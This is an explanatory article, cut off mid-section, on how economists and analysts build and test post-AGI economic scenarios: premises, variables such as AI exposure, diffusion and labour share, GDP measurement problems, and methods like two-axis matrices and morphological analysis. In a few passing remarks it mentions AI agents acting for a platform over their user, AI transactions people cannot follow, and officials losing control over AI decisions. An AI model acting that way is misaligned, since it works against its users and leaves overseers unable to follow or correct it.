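# Post-AGI economic and social scenarios: how they are built and tested

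## What a post-AGI scenario is and what it takes as given

A post-AGI scenario is an internally consistent account of a society that already uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Economists, AI researchers and policy analysts write these scenarios to work out what would happen to wages, ownership, institutions and human influence once AI systems work throughout the economy and people routinely cooperate with them. They take that situation as given and don't try to predict when it will come about.

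A scenario in this sense describes a possibility, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. Economists often work out a scenario's consequences with a stylised model, which is a deliberately simple mathematical model that isolates a few forces. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) feed three sets of assumptions about AI into a single model of the economy. They write that the scenarios "are not predictions", give them no probabilities, and call the model a "stark simplification".

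A detailed story about the future can be a forecast rather than a scenario in this sense, as *AI 2027* is. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two alternative endings for it, but they described it as their best guess and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy".

### Judging a claim that begins with "if"

The claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 is a forecast, which anyone with an agreed definition of AGI can check in January 2031. The claim that wages make up a smaller part of an economy's income if AI does most of the work is conditional, so the date AGI arrives is not evidence for or against it. A critic has to show that the conclusion does not follow from the premise, perhaps because people would spend their new wealth on services that only other people can provide. Events would refute the claim only if a society came to rely on AGI and wages kept their share of income anyway.

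Predictions with dates can be checked against events, as has been done for *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and found that progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. This result helps assess the timetable, but it provides little evidence about whether companies and governments would behave as the scenario describes once the systems exist.

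In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked the same respondents how likely each was and what the US economy would look like in each case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sample was 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent chance. With no scenario specified, the median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent. Under rapid progress, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists expected annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, with labour force participation falling from 62 to 55 percent.

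Karger and colleagues then broke down the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes and found that it came more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. If that is right, most of the disagreement would remain even after experts agreed on a date for AGI, which is a fair reason to study AGI's economic effects separately from its timing.

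The survey's scenarios describe what AI can do, but respondents were told that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. So each respondent had to make their own guess about diffusion, the share of the work AI could do that it is actually used for. Some of the disagreement about effects is probably disagreement about diffusion. A post-AGI scenario removes that ambiguity by specifying the level of diffusion in its premise.

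### Where the approach comes from

Trammell and Korinek (2021), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, trace the underlying worry to at least 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that AI would soon replace all human labour. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson applied the "assume it exists, then work out the rest" method at book length. He assumed that engineers could copy human minds into software, and used standard economics and social science to work out how the copies would live and earn.

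Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, brought the method to economic policymakers through the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He set out three cases: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. His definition of AGI was broader than the one above, covering any intellectual task a human can perform. He thought each case had more than a 10 percent chance, and he advised governments to test their tax, welfare and financial systems against all three. He reasoned, as an investor does in holding a portfolio, that planning for a single outcome is unwise when experts disagree this much. Two of his cases carry dates, so they fall between scenario and forecast. He presented the accompanying model results, from work with Donghyun Suh, as an illustration of possibilities.

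Economists met at Asilomar in California in March 2024 to discuss transformative AI, their usual term for AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) drew on their discussions. A larger effort followed at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation that had published a volume on the economics of AI in 2019, when commercial systems did narrow tasks. For a conference at Stanford in September 2025, the organisers asked economists to suspend disbelief. The *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reprints the instruction to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists" and think through what follows in each author's field. The effort produced sixteen studies, on subjects from innovation and market power to taxation and the search for meaning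 without work.

A separate series of workshops brought in philosophers, political scientists and AI safety researchers. The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, which covers the first workshop in 2025, reports that no speaker proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI, and that the best plan available was still, roughly, "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The organiser who wrote it also wished the speakers had been pushed to state more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. The organisers planned a follow-up in San Diego that December on culture, economics and governance. The *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third meeting, in Berkeley in May 2026, about what stable arrangements a society might reach if it no longer needed human labour.

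Machine learning researchers have asked the same question about their own work. P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, part of the ICLR machine learning conference in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, told participants to set aside whether AGI will happen and asked, "Assuming AGI becomes widely available, what research remains relevant?"

### Capability, deployment, transformation

"AGI is here" could describe several quite different situations. The clearest way of separating them comes from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US policy research organisation RAND. They distinguish three stages:

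- **Capability existence**: a system with the ability exists somewhere, most likely inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment**: companies have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- **Onset of societal transformation**: AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states, at a significant scale.

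People who seem to contradict each other may have different stages in mind. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Such stages have been far apart before. When US factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues think AI may not take as long, because companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

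A post-AGI scenario takes AI capability and deployment as given and tries to describe the transformation that follows. If it started from capability alone, its author would also have to guess how fast AI was adopted, and a reader who saw wages barely move couldn't tell whether AI had little effect on wages or few firms had used it. The premise is usually stronger than RAND's definition of deployment because it has AI in use across the whole economy, not just in some popular products.

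A scenario that starts late leaves out the transition. Whoever bought the machines early may own most of the economy by the time the scenario opens. One of the NBER studies argues that the order in which jobs disappear also affects how hard people find it to adjust. An author who skips the transition still has to include its results in the starting conditions.

AI may also keep advancing after AGI arrives. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise set aside the date of AGI and ask how AI would develop afterwards. They think progress might keep accelerating, so that society would go through a series of transformations instead of one step change. They also allow that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. A scenario that keeps AI at human level therefore makes an extra assumption,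 which its author should state.

### What surveys say about the gap between the stages

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers substantially changed their estimates of when machines could outperform human workers, and the 2023 figures still appear in most discussions of AGI. They come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group was asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

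Both survey questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69-year gap between the estimates was not meant to measure the time between capability and deployment. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless read it that way in the RAND report, writing that the 2116 estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". (Language models drafted most of the report's text, with human researchers directing and checking it.) Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, because a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job, and they say they do not know what explains it. It may be a framing effect, since the people who answered about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have had adoption in mind despite the instruction.

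So the gap doesn't measure how long deployment takes, and the history of electrification is better evidence that the stages differ. The two dates do show that a small change in what "AI can do everything" refers to can shift expert opinion by a lifetime, so a scenario's author has good reason to specify which tasks and which jobs AI has taken over.

Both dates are old by the standards of this field. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimate for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By 2026,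 Genewein and colleagues could cite AI runs that had produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and discuss what happens when such runs cost a few dollars.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These newer forecasts all concern AI's capability and give no date for an economy that runs on AGI.

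### What the premise has to specify

A usable premise covers what AI can do, how widely people use it, and which roles people keep. Authors differ most obviously on capability. The NBER authors worked from a phrase of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at least as capable as the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. P-AGI's *Call For Papers* requires only a system that performs most tasks at or beyond human level. Physical work is easy to forget, but an economy with highly capable software and limited robots still needs many people to do it. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid advances in robotics out of their model, while in Karger and colleagues' rapid case, robots can assist in any home or factory.

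"Human–AI cooperation is already pervasive" is just as open to interpretation. It may mean that workers decide what to do, use AI tools for parts of it and remain responsible for the whole. Economists call this augmentation, as opposed to automation, where AI does the task outright.

In a post-AGI scenario, people may delegate work to agents, which are AI systems that carry a job through from a stated goal to a finished result. In the moderate case of Karger and colleagues, AI can take over almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. The person's role shrinks to choosing the goal and verification, which means checking that the result is what the user needed. P-AGI's organisers raise a similar question about science when they ask whether people will end up validating machines' discoveries or posing questions for machines to resolve.

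Another possibility is that AI agents deal with one another on people's behalf. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of the NBER volume, Shahidi and co-authors consider an economy in which agents search, bargain and make contracts at almost no cost. They call it the "Coasean Singularity", after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because dealing through markets is expensive. If dealing becomes nearly free, much of the reason for large firms goes away. People in such an economy might learn of a transaction only afterwards, if at all, and it would matter a lot whether an agent acts for its user or for the platform that supplies it.

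The same AI could support all of these arrangements, but people would probably get their income very differently under each. Someone who directs tools sells labour, while someone whose agents trade with other agents may live mainly on income from assets. Societies can also reserve work for people even if machines could do it. Korinek calls such jobs "nostalgic" and gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. The survey by Grace and colleagues excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, so even "full automation" in their sense would leave some jobs to people.

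### Four ideas from economics

*Capital* is whatever people own and use to produce things, such as buildings, machines, computers and software. An AI system counts as capital because somebody owns it and collects the income from its work.

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent today in the figures that Korinek and colleagues use. It can fall while wages rise. Suppose an economy earns 100 and workers receive 60. If income doubles to 200 and workers receive 80, their pay rises by a third but their share falls from 60 to 40 percent. A claim that labour "loses" could therefore refer to either pay or share.

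The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input or task replaces another when relative costs change. In the kind of model that Korinek and colleagues use, if AI cuts the price of a task to a quarter while other prices and total output stay the same, people use 4^σ times as much of the task, where σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.5, they use twice as much at a quarter of the price, so spending on the task halves. With σ at 2, they use sixteen times as much and spending quadruples.

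When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks that AI makes cheaper take up a smaller share of spending, and the tasks that are still scarce take up a larger one. This helps workers if the scarce tasks need people, but workers also lose every task that machines take over. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5 but note that published estimates fall on both sides of one, so much of any scenario depends on a number that economists have not settled.

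*General equilibrium* means working out all markets together, so that a change in one affects the others. A study of accountants alone would show AI taking their work. A general equilibrium model also includes the other jobs accountants move into, where they compete with the people already there, and what clients buy with the money they save on accounting.

The effect of new technology on wages also depends on how quickly firms can add capital. In standard models, firms can always build more machines in the long run, so capital keeps earning its usual return and the gains from new technology go to workers as higher wages. Over a few years, firms cannot build fast enough, and owners of existing capital keep part of the gain. The long-run result depends on production still needing human labour, and a post-AGI scenario may assume that it no longer does.

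In late 2026 the premise is still far from being met. Korinek and colleagues report that measured AI use has grown rapidly, but that its effects on the labour market remain fairly muted in economy-wide data. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), their scenarios for 2030 range from AI being used in 4 percent of the economy's tasks to AI doing nearly a third of its work.

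## Choosing what to fix and what to track

Anyone writing a post-AGI scenario has to decide early which quantities to assume (exogenous, in economists' terms) and which to explain (endogenous). Korinek and colleagues, whose scenarios run to 2030, assume values for how much work AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces the worker, how many new tasks it creates for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. They then use a model to calculate growth, wages, the labour share and unemployment.

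Which variables to fix and which to track depends on the question. Korinek and colleagues assume a rate of adoption because they want to know what adoption does to wages. Someone who studies regulation might instead assume that AI has cut wages and try to explain how far voters then let companies use it.

Leaving a quantity out also fixes it, usually at its present level. For example, Korinek and colleagues leave out robotics, so AI never affects physical work in their model. This is the main reason they stop in 2030.

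### How two meanings of "AGI" lead to opposite results

Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by an economist who has worked at OpenAI, defines AGI as a system that can do every task any human can do, with robots for the physical ones. He supposes that the US has 100 million such workers, roughly one for each advanced AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and that their number doubles every year. He puts them into a standard formula in which output depends on capital (K), labour (L) and the level of technology (A):

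Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If labour doubles and capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59 percent. Cunningham's draft says a third, which looks like a slip, and the correct figure strengthens his argument. Some of the extra output goes into buildings and machines, so capital grows too, and before long GDP is roughly doubling each year. Growth slows only when land, energy or minerals run short. In this economy an AGI and a person who do the same work earn the same, so once AGIs far outnumber people, the human share of total wages roughly halves every year.

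O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, define AGI as a system that can do "almost any intellectual task that a human can do". They don't calculate its effect on growth, but a rough estimate is easy to make. Suppose that labour is the only input, that 62 percent of work is cognitive (the share of US employment in Korinek and colleagues' data), and that the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 0.5. If AI does unlimited cognitive work for free and people still do the physical work, output can rise to at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6 times its present level. If every cognitive worker could retrain for a physical job, the limit would be about seven times. All the income would go to people who do physical work, because AI's work costs nothing.

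A definition of "AGI" that includes robots implies explosive growth in which workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, while one that leaves them out implies a single large rise in output that goes entirely to workers. Both results hold however far the AI exceeds human intelligence.

The computing power each AGI worker needs can change the result just as much. If each needs a thousand chips instead of one, Cunningham's 100 million workers become 100,000. If that number doubles every year, it takes ten years to get back to 100 million.

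It also matters whether AI works as a tool or as an agent. If AI is a tool that needs an hour of human direction and checking for every ten hours' worth of work it does, the time people have for directing and checking would limit output, much as physical work does above.

### Do economists keep to the premise?

Cunningham complains that some people seem to accept that AGI could exist but still expect the world to stay recognisable. His examples include the economist Tyler Cowen, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the experts in Karger and colleagues' survey. By his reading, those experts expected annual growth to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

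He answers the usual objections. If some task holds up the rest of production, he argues, an AI that can do everything people do can do that task too, so anyone who points to such a bottleneck is describing a world without AGI. He thinks several recent economic papers find modest effects for this reason, because they assume AGI is decades away. To address slow adoption, he supposes that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap to potential output each year. If potential output doubles annually, actual output still almost triples in five years. This answer is weaker than it looks, because it lets fast adopters make up for slow ones. If hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly and other businesses depend on them, they could still hold up the rest of production.

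Cunningham acknowledges that he and the people he disagrees with may just define AGI differently. This is partly true of the survey, whose rapid scenario has AI surpass people at *most* cognitive and physical tasks. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, output still has a ceiling unless AI surpasses people at *every* task. But even the 2.7-fold ceiling above would add about four percentage points to annual growth if the economy reached it over 25 years. Respondents who expected much less were probably also assuming slow adoption or tight regulation.

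O'Neill and colleagues similarly explain the spread of growth forecasts by saying that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that experts in their study disagreed more about AI's effects than about its speed, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation.

### Technical variables and their current readings

Researchers usually estimate how much work is within AI's reach from lists of the tasks in each occupation. In a widely used scheme from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. On this scale, 94 percent of work in computer and mathematical occupations is within AI's reach. The scores reflect what models could do in early 2023, and a high score doesn't mean that AI can do the task without a person.

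Massenkoff and McCrory built a different measure for Anthropic, called observed exposure, from records of how people use its assistant, Claude. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Assistive use gets half the weight of fully automated use. Observed exposure is 33 percent for computer and mathematical occupations, far below the theoretical figure. Thirty percent of all workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero. Korinek and colleagues put average observed exposure across all US occupations at 14 percent of work, with 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent elsewhere.

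That figure comes from late 2025 and from one company's product. It also depends on both what AI can do and what people use it for. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills. A language model could speed up this task, but Anthropic's researchers had not seen Claude do it, so it counts as zero. Korinek and colleagues call their 14 percent conservative. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the June report of its Economic Index, respondents said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests. But around 30 percent of them had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

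Diffusion is harder to measure, because nobody counts how often workers use AI on the tasks it could do. Most surveys ask only whether a firm uses it. The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives results for late 2025, and the consultancy page Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces newer results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a McKinsey survey and with payment records from Ramp, a business spending platform.

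| What counts as use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Same question, unweighted by employment | To 4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Same, after a change of wording | To 1 Nov 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
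| US individual uses generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
| US business in Ramp's data paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Executive says the firm actively uses AI | Published Feb 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey respondent reports regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

These figures describe different populations, so they don't contradict one another. Benaich points out that Ramp's records miss free tools and that a firm may pay for software its staff rarely open. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census series is the best of these for a scenario about a whole economy, because it represents US employers generally.

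Its wording has changed twice, however. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", then about AI in any business function. Measured adoption then jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026) traces this change through the survey documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share of firms answering yes hardly moved, but more now say they do not know (IBTimes UK 2026, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*).

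All the firm figures overstate how much work AI has spread to, which is the measure of diffusion a scenario needs. In the Census data, 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Korinek and colleagues therefore start diffusion at 10 percent. Multiplying this by 14 percent exposure implies that AI takes part in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

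Estimates of the gain per task vary even more. Korinek and colleagues use field trials and leading firms to set a starting gain equivalent to 35 to 57 percent more output on tasks done with AI. An estimate from Claude conversations implies nearly five times as much. Chat records probably overstate the gain, since people choose which tasks to bring to AI and may spend time checking the answer after the conversation ends. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports on new Census data about how much faster workers finish tasks with AI.

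To measure the automation share, Anthropic counts conversations in which the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out, or only sends back corrections. In September 2025 Anthropic found this pattern in 77 percent of business use through its API, which lets a company's own software call the model, and in about half of use on its chat site. By November the chat figure was 45 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

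These percentages are shares of conversations, so a two-line translation counts as much as a long report. They also cover only one supplier. Firms themselves report milder effects. In the Census working paper, 66 percent of firms that use AI said they use it only to augment tasks.

Cunningham counts computing power in chips, but a scenario must also specify how much work each chip can do. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. That growth rate is little help in estimating how many AI workers a society could run once it had trained them. In usage records from Anthropic's June report, a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as one about tasks from the worst-paid third. If that pattern lasts,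 replacing a marketing manager will take more computing power than replacing a clerk. Electricity use is easier to measure, but the work done per unit of electricity changes as chips become more efficient.

### Economic variables

Average wages can mislead when AI affects some jobs more than others. Anthropic found that workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure. If many of these higher-paid workers lost their jobs, the average wage of people still in work could fall even if nobody's pay had changed. A scenario therefore needs to track wages by group. Korinek and colleagues use two groups, cognitive and other, and assume everyone within a group earns the same, which hides any gap between a junior and a senior lawyer.

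The labour share doesn't show who owns the capital. A fall from 60 to 40 percent would hurt most households much less if they held shares in AI companies than if only a few founders did. Wealth surveys show some of this, though they tend to miss the richest people. Korinek and colleagues' model has no separate owners, so it cannot show how unequal a society becomes.

Unemployment figures include only people who want a job and are looking for one, so they leave out those who give up and can leave out people who never started working. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, including young ones. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14 percent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant drop. Some of those who didn't start such jobs may have stayed in education or taken other work.

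### Where GDP misleads

GDP adds up final goods and services at market prices, which works badly when prices approach zero. Suppose people spend 10 of every 100 dollars on legal advice. AI then cuts the price of that advice by 99 percent, and people use ten times as much. Their spending on it falls from 10 dollars to 1. If everything else stays the same, output rises by 90 percent at the old prices and by about 1 percent at the new ones. US statisticians combine old and new prices, and update the prices every year. If the price of legal advice fell gradually, their method would show growth of roughly 10 percent.

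Cunningham considers the possibility that people will pay extra for services from other people, and replies that the output of every other good would still double each year. But as those goods became cheaper, their share of spending would shrink, and the share spent on human services, which can't double every year, would grow. Measured GDP growth could then be modest in a society that produced vastly more of almost everything, so Cunningham and an economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth may partly be describing the same world.

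GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves. Someone who drafts a will with AI instead of paying a lawyer lowers GDP but still gets a will. In Anthropic's survey, 27 percent of users said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of benefit out of their model.

Trade between AI agents creates a different problem. Suppose a household pays an agent 100 dollars to arrange a holiday, and the agent pays 80 of it to other agents that find flights and bargain with hotels. GDP rises by 100 dollars however many agents take part, because it excludes purchases used to make something else. A large volume of payments between agents may therefore be a poor measure of output. Anthropic expects that AIs may increasingly exchange things with one another in ways people can't easily follow, which would make it harder to tell which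 products are final.

GDP does include investment, though, so it rises when companies' agents order chips, robots and power stations to run more agents, even if households consume no more. An economy in which machines mostly built other machines could grow very fast while people were no better off.

O'Neill and colleagues object to GDP even when statisticians measure it well. They argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that economic activity remains closely tied to energy and material use. An author can track other things alongside GDP without accepting all of that. Household consumption, median income after tax and hours of paid work would show whether people share in growth, and counts of homes or medical treatments don't depend on prices.

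### Organisations

Verification capacity is how much AI output people can check properly. No official statistic covers it. Benaich advises firms to track human review and error rates for each use of AI, which would help, but few firms publish such figures. Usage logs can record that somebody accepted an answer, but not whether they could judge it.

There is better data on delegation. Anthropic rates how far users leave decisions to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its agent for programming and other long tasks, score 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary conversations. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more when doing the same kind of task. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The records don't show how much the person planned beforehand or rewrote afterwards.

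Firm size matters because cheap agents might let small firms do what only large ones can do now, or let large firms grow without hiring. In Willison's averages of recent Census surveys, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with between 21 and 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. The number of employees will become a poor measure of firm size if five people can run a thousand agents. The employment-weighted adoption rate has the same weakness, since a firm that replaces its staff with AI counts for less.

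### Politics and culture

Falling wages shrink the tax base wherever governments rely on taxing pay. Public accounts show how much revenue comes from wages, but not how much a government could raise from capital if owners can move it abroad. Voting power is even harder to measure, because turnout and the right to vote are easy to record but could stay the same while elected officials lost control over what AI systems decide. A related variable is how far the state depends on its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An author could track the shares of revenue and staff that come from the population, though neither measures how much a government fears strikes or protest.

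Surveys can measure whether people trust AI, but people may rely on a system they distrust because their employer requires it. Trust also affects other variables. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) compares this effect to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. The paper criticises accounts of gradual human disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

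Evidence on the meaning of work is thin. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies in which people in more automatable jobs were less satisfied, but the data date from 2013. In Anthropic's survey, people who delegated more to Claude were more hopeful about AI's effect on the meaning of their work. But they may have been more enthusiastic about AI to begin with, and only 12 percent of respondents were women.

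There is no established measure of the source of ideas, meaning how much of a society's culture and research starts with people. Counting AI-written text doesn't measure this, because a person may have supplied the argument and had Claude write it up, or may have typed one line and accepted the result.

Jedlička's criticism also applies to the technical variables. If people organise against AI or grow attached to it, they change how widely it spreads, and they may do so at different speeds in different countries. An author who fixes diffusion at a high level has therefore assumed that any political or cultural opposition failed or never formed, and the rest of the scenario has to be consistent with that.

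## Writing a consistent set of scenarios

Ten variables with three possible states each can combine in 59,049 ways. Many of these combinations make little sense, such as an economy where AI does nearly all the work and most households still live on wages. Scenario writers need a way to narrow them to a few that are internally consistent and differ enough to be worth comparing.

*Methoden der Zukunfts- und Szenarioanalyse* (2022), a methods survey from the German futures institute IZT, sorts scenario techniques into three families: extending trends, combining variables by formal rules, and creative storytelling. Extending trends is of little use for post-AGI scenarios, because today's trends in wages and employment come from an economy in which most work needs people. Most published AI scenarios therefore rely on formal rules, storytelling or both.

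### Two axes and four scenarios

The quickest formal procedure is the two-axis matrix. The author lists the main uncertainties, picks two that matter a lot and are hard to predict, chooses two contrasting values for each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) applies this procedure to the year 2030, using workshops with companies' chief strategy officers. Its axes are the pace of AI progress and the share of workers with the skills to use AI.

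| | Widespread AI skills | Limited AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | *Supercharged Progress*: people direct fleets of AI agents, and world growth nears double digits | *The Age of Displacement*: technology takes over more than half of all tasks, and unemployment spikes |
| **Incremental AI progress** | *Co-Pilot Economy*: AI mostly helps workers, and productivity rises steadily | *Stalled Progress*: firms automate to make up for scarce skills, and growth is patchy |

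The matrix works best when the axes are independent, so that all four combinations are real possibilities, but these axes affect each other. In the Co-Pilot Economy, early job losses lead to investment in training. In the Age of Displacement, automating work has become much cheaper than retraining people. If fast AI progress usually makes retraining a poor investment, Supercharged Progress is much less likely than the other three scenarios, though the matrix gives all four equal space. The World Economic Forum also notes that there is no standard global measure of AI literacy, so nobody can check how far the world has moved along the skills axis.

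The scenarios also tie other assumptions to the axes. In both slow-progress scenarios, the market value of AI companies falls sharply in the mid-2020s. AI could progress slowly without a crash, so a reader can't tell how much of the outcome comes from slow progress and how much from the crash.

The matrix also doesn't test whether the details of a story fit together. In the Age of Displacement, wages fall worldwide and consumers lose confidence while productivity and profit margins rise. Somebody has to buy the extra output, perhaps rich owners or firms building more AI, and what the economy produces would depend on who buys it.

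### Striking out impossible combinations

Morphological analysis can handle more than two variables. The scenario writer lists the possible states of each variable, checks every pair of states, and removes any scenario that contains two states that can't occur together. This saves a lot of work because one impossible pair can rule out many scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method to write five AI scenarios with two endings each. CFG published the stories in *The future of AI* and its method separately. The team started with 25 parameters and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the US, the EU and China have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers, and each pair of answers the team ruled out removed up to 128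 of them.

One rule excluded any US–China arms race without automated AI research, because CFG thought governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority. This is debatable, since governments can race to build something they only expect to be possible. CFG also removed scenarios it considered irrelevant. It left out worlds where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not misused on a large scale. CFG excluded this combination "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The proportion of its scenarios in which open models cause harm therefore doesn't show how likely that harm is.

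Because CFG published its rules, readers can find mistakes in them. For example, CFG defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year in its list of parameters, but as at least a year in its explanation of a rule about narrow leads. The rule makes sense only with the first definition.

Of the parameters CFG dropped, job loss and AI uptake matter most for a scenario about work and income. CFG dropped them because it wanted causally independent parameters and saw these two as consequences of the others. But job losses could turn voters against AI, and those voters could then push for a treaty restricting it. Requiring parameters to be independent removes this kind of feedback from the scenarios.

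Pairs can also be graded for consistency. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios of future civilisations to work out what telescopes might detect, scored each pair from 0 to 3 and kept those with at least a 2. People made the decisions, with arguments supplied by Anthropic's Claude. Three scenarios remained for the global political, economic and social factors.

### Scoring how states support one another

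Two states can be compatible without lasting long together. For example, a country could have a few very rich AI owners and generous income support, but the owners might spend years lobbying against the taxes that pay for that support. Analysts use cross-impact balance analysis to find combinations that such pressures would not change.

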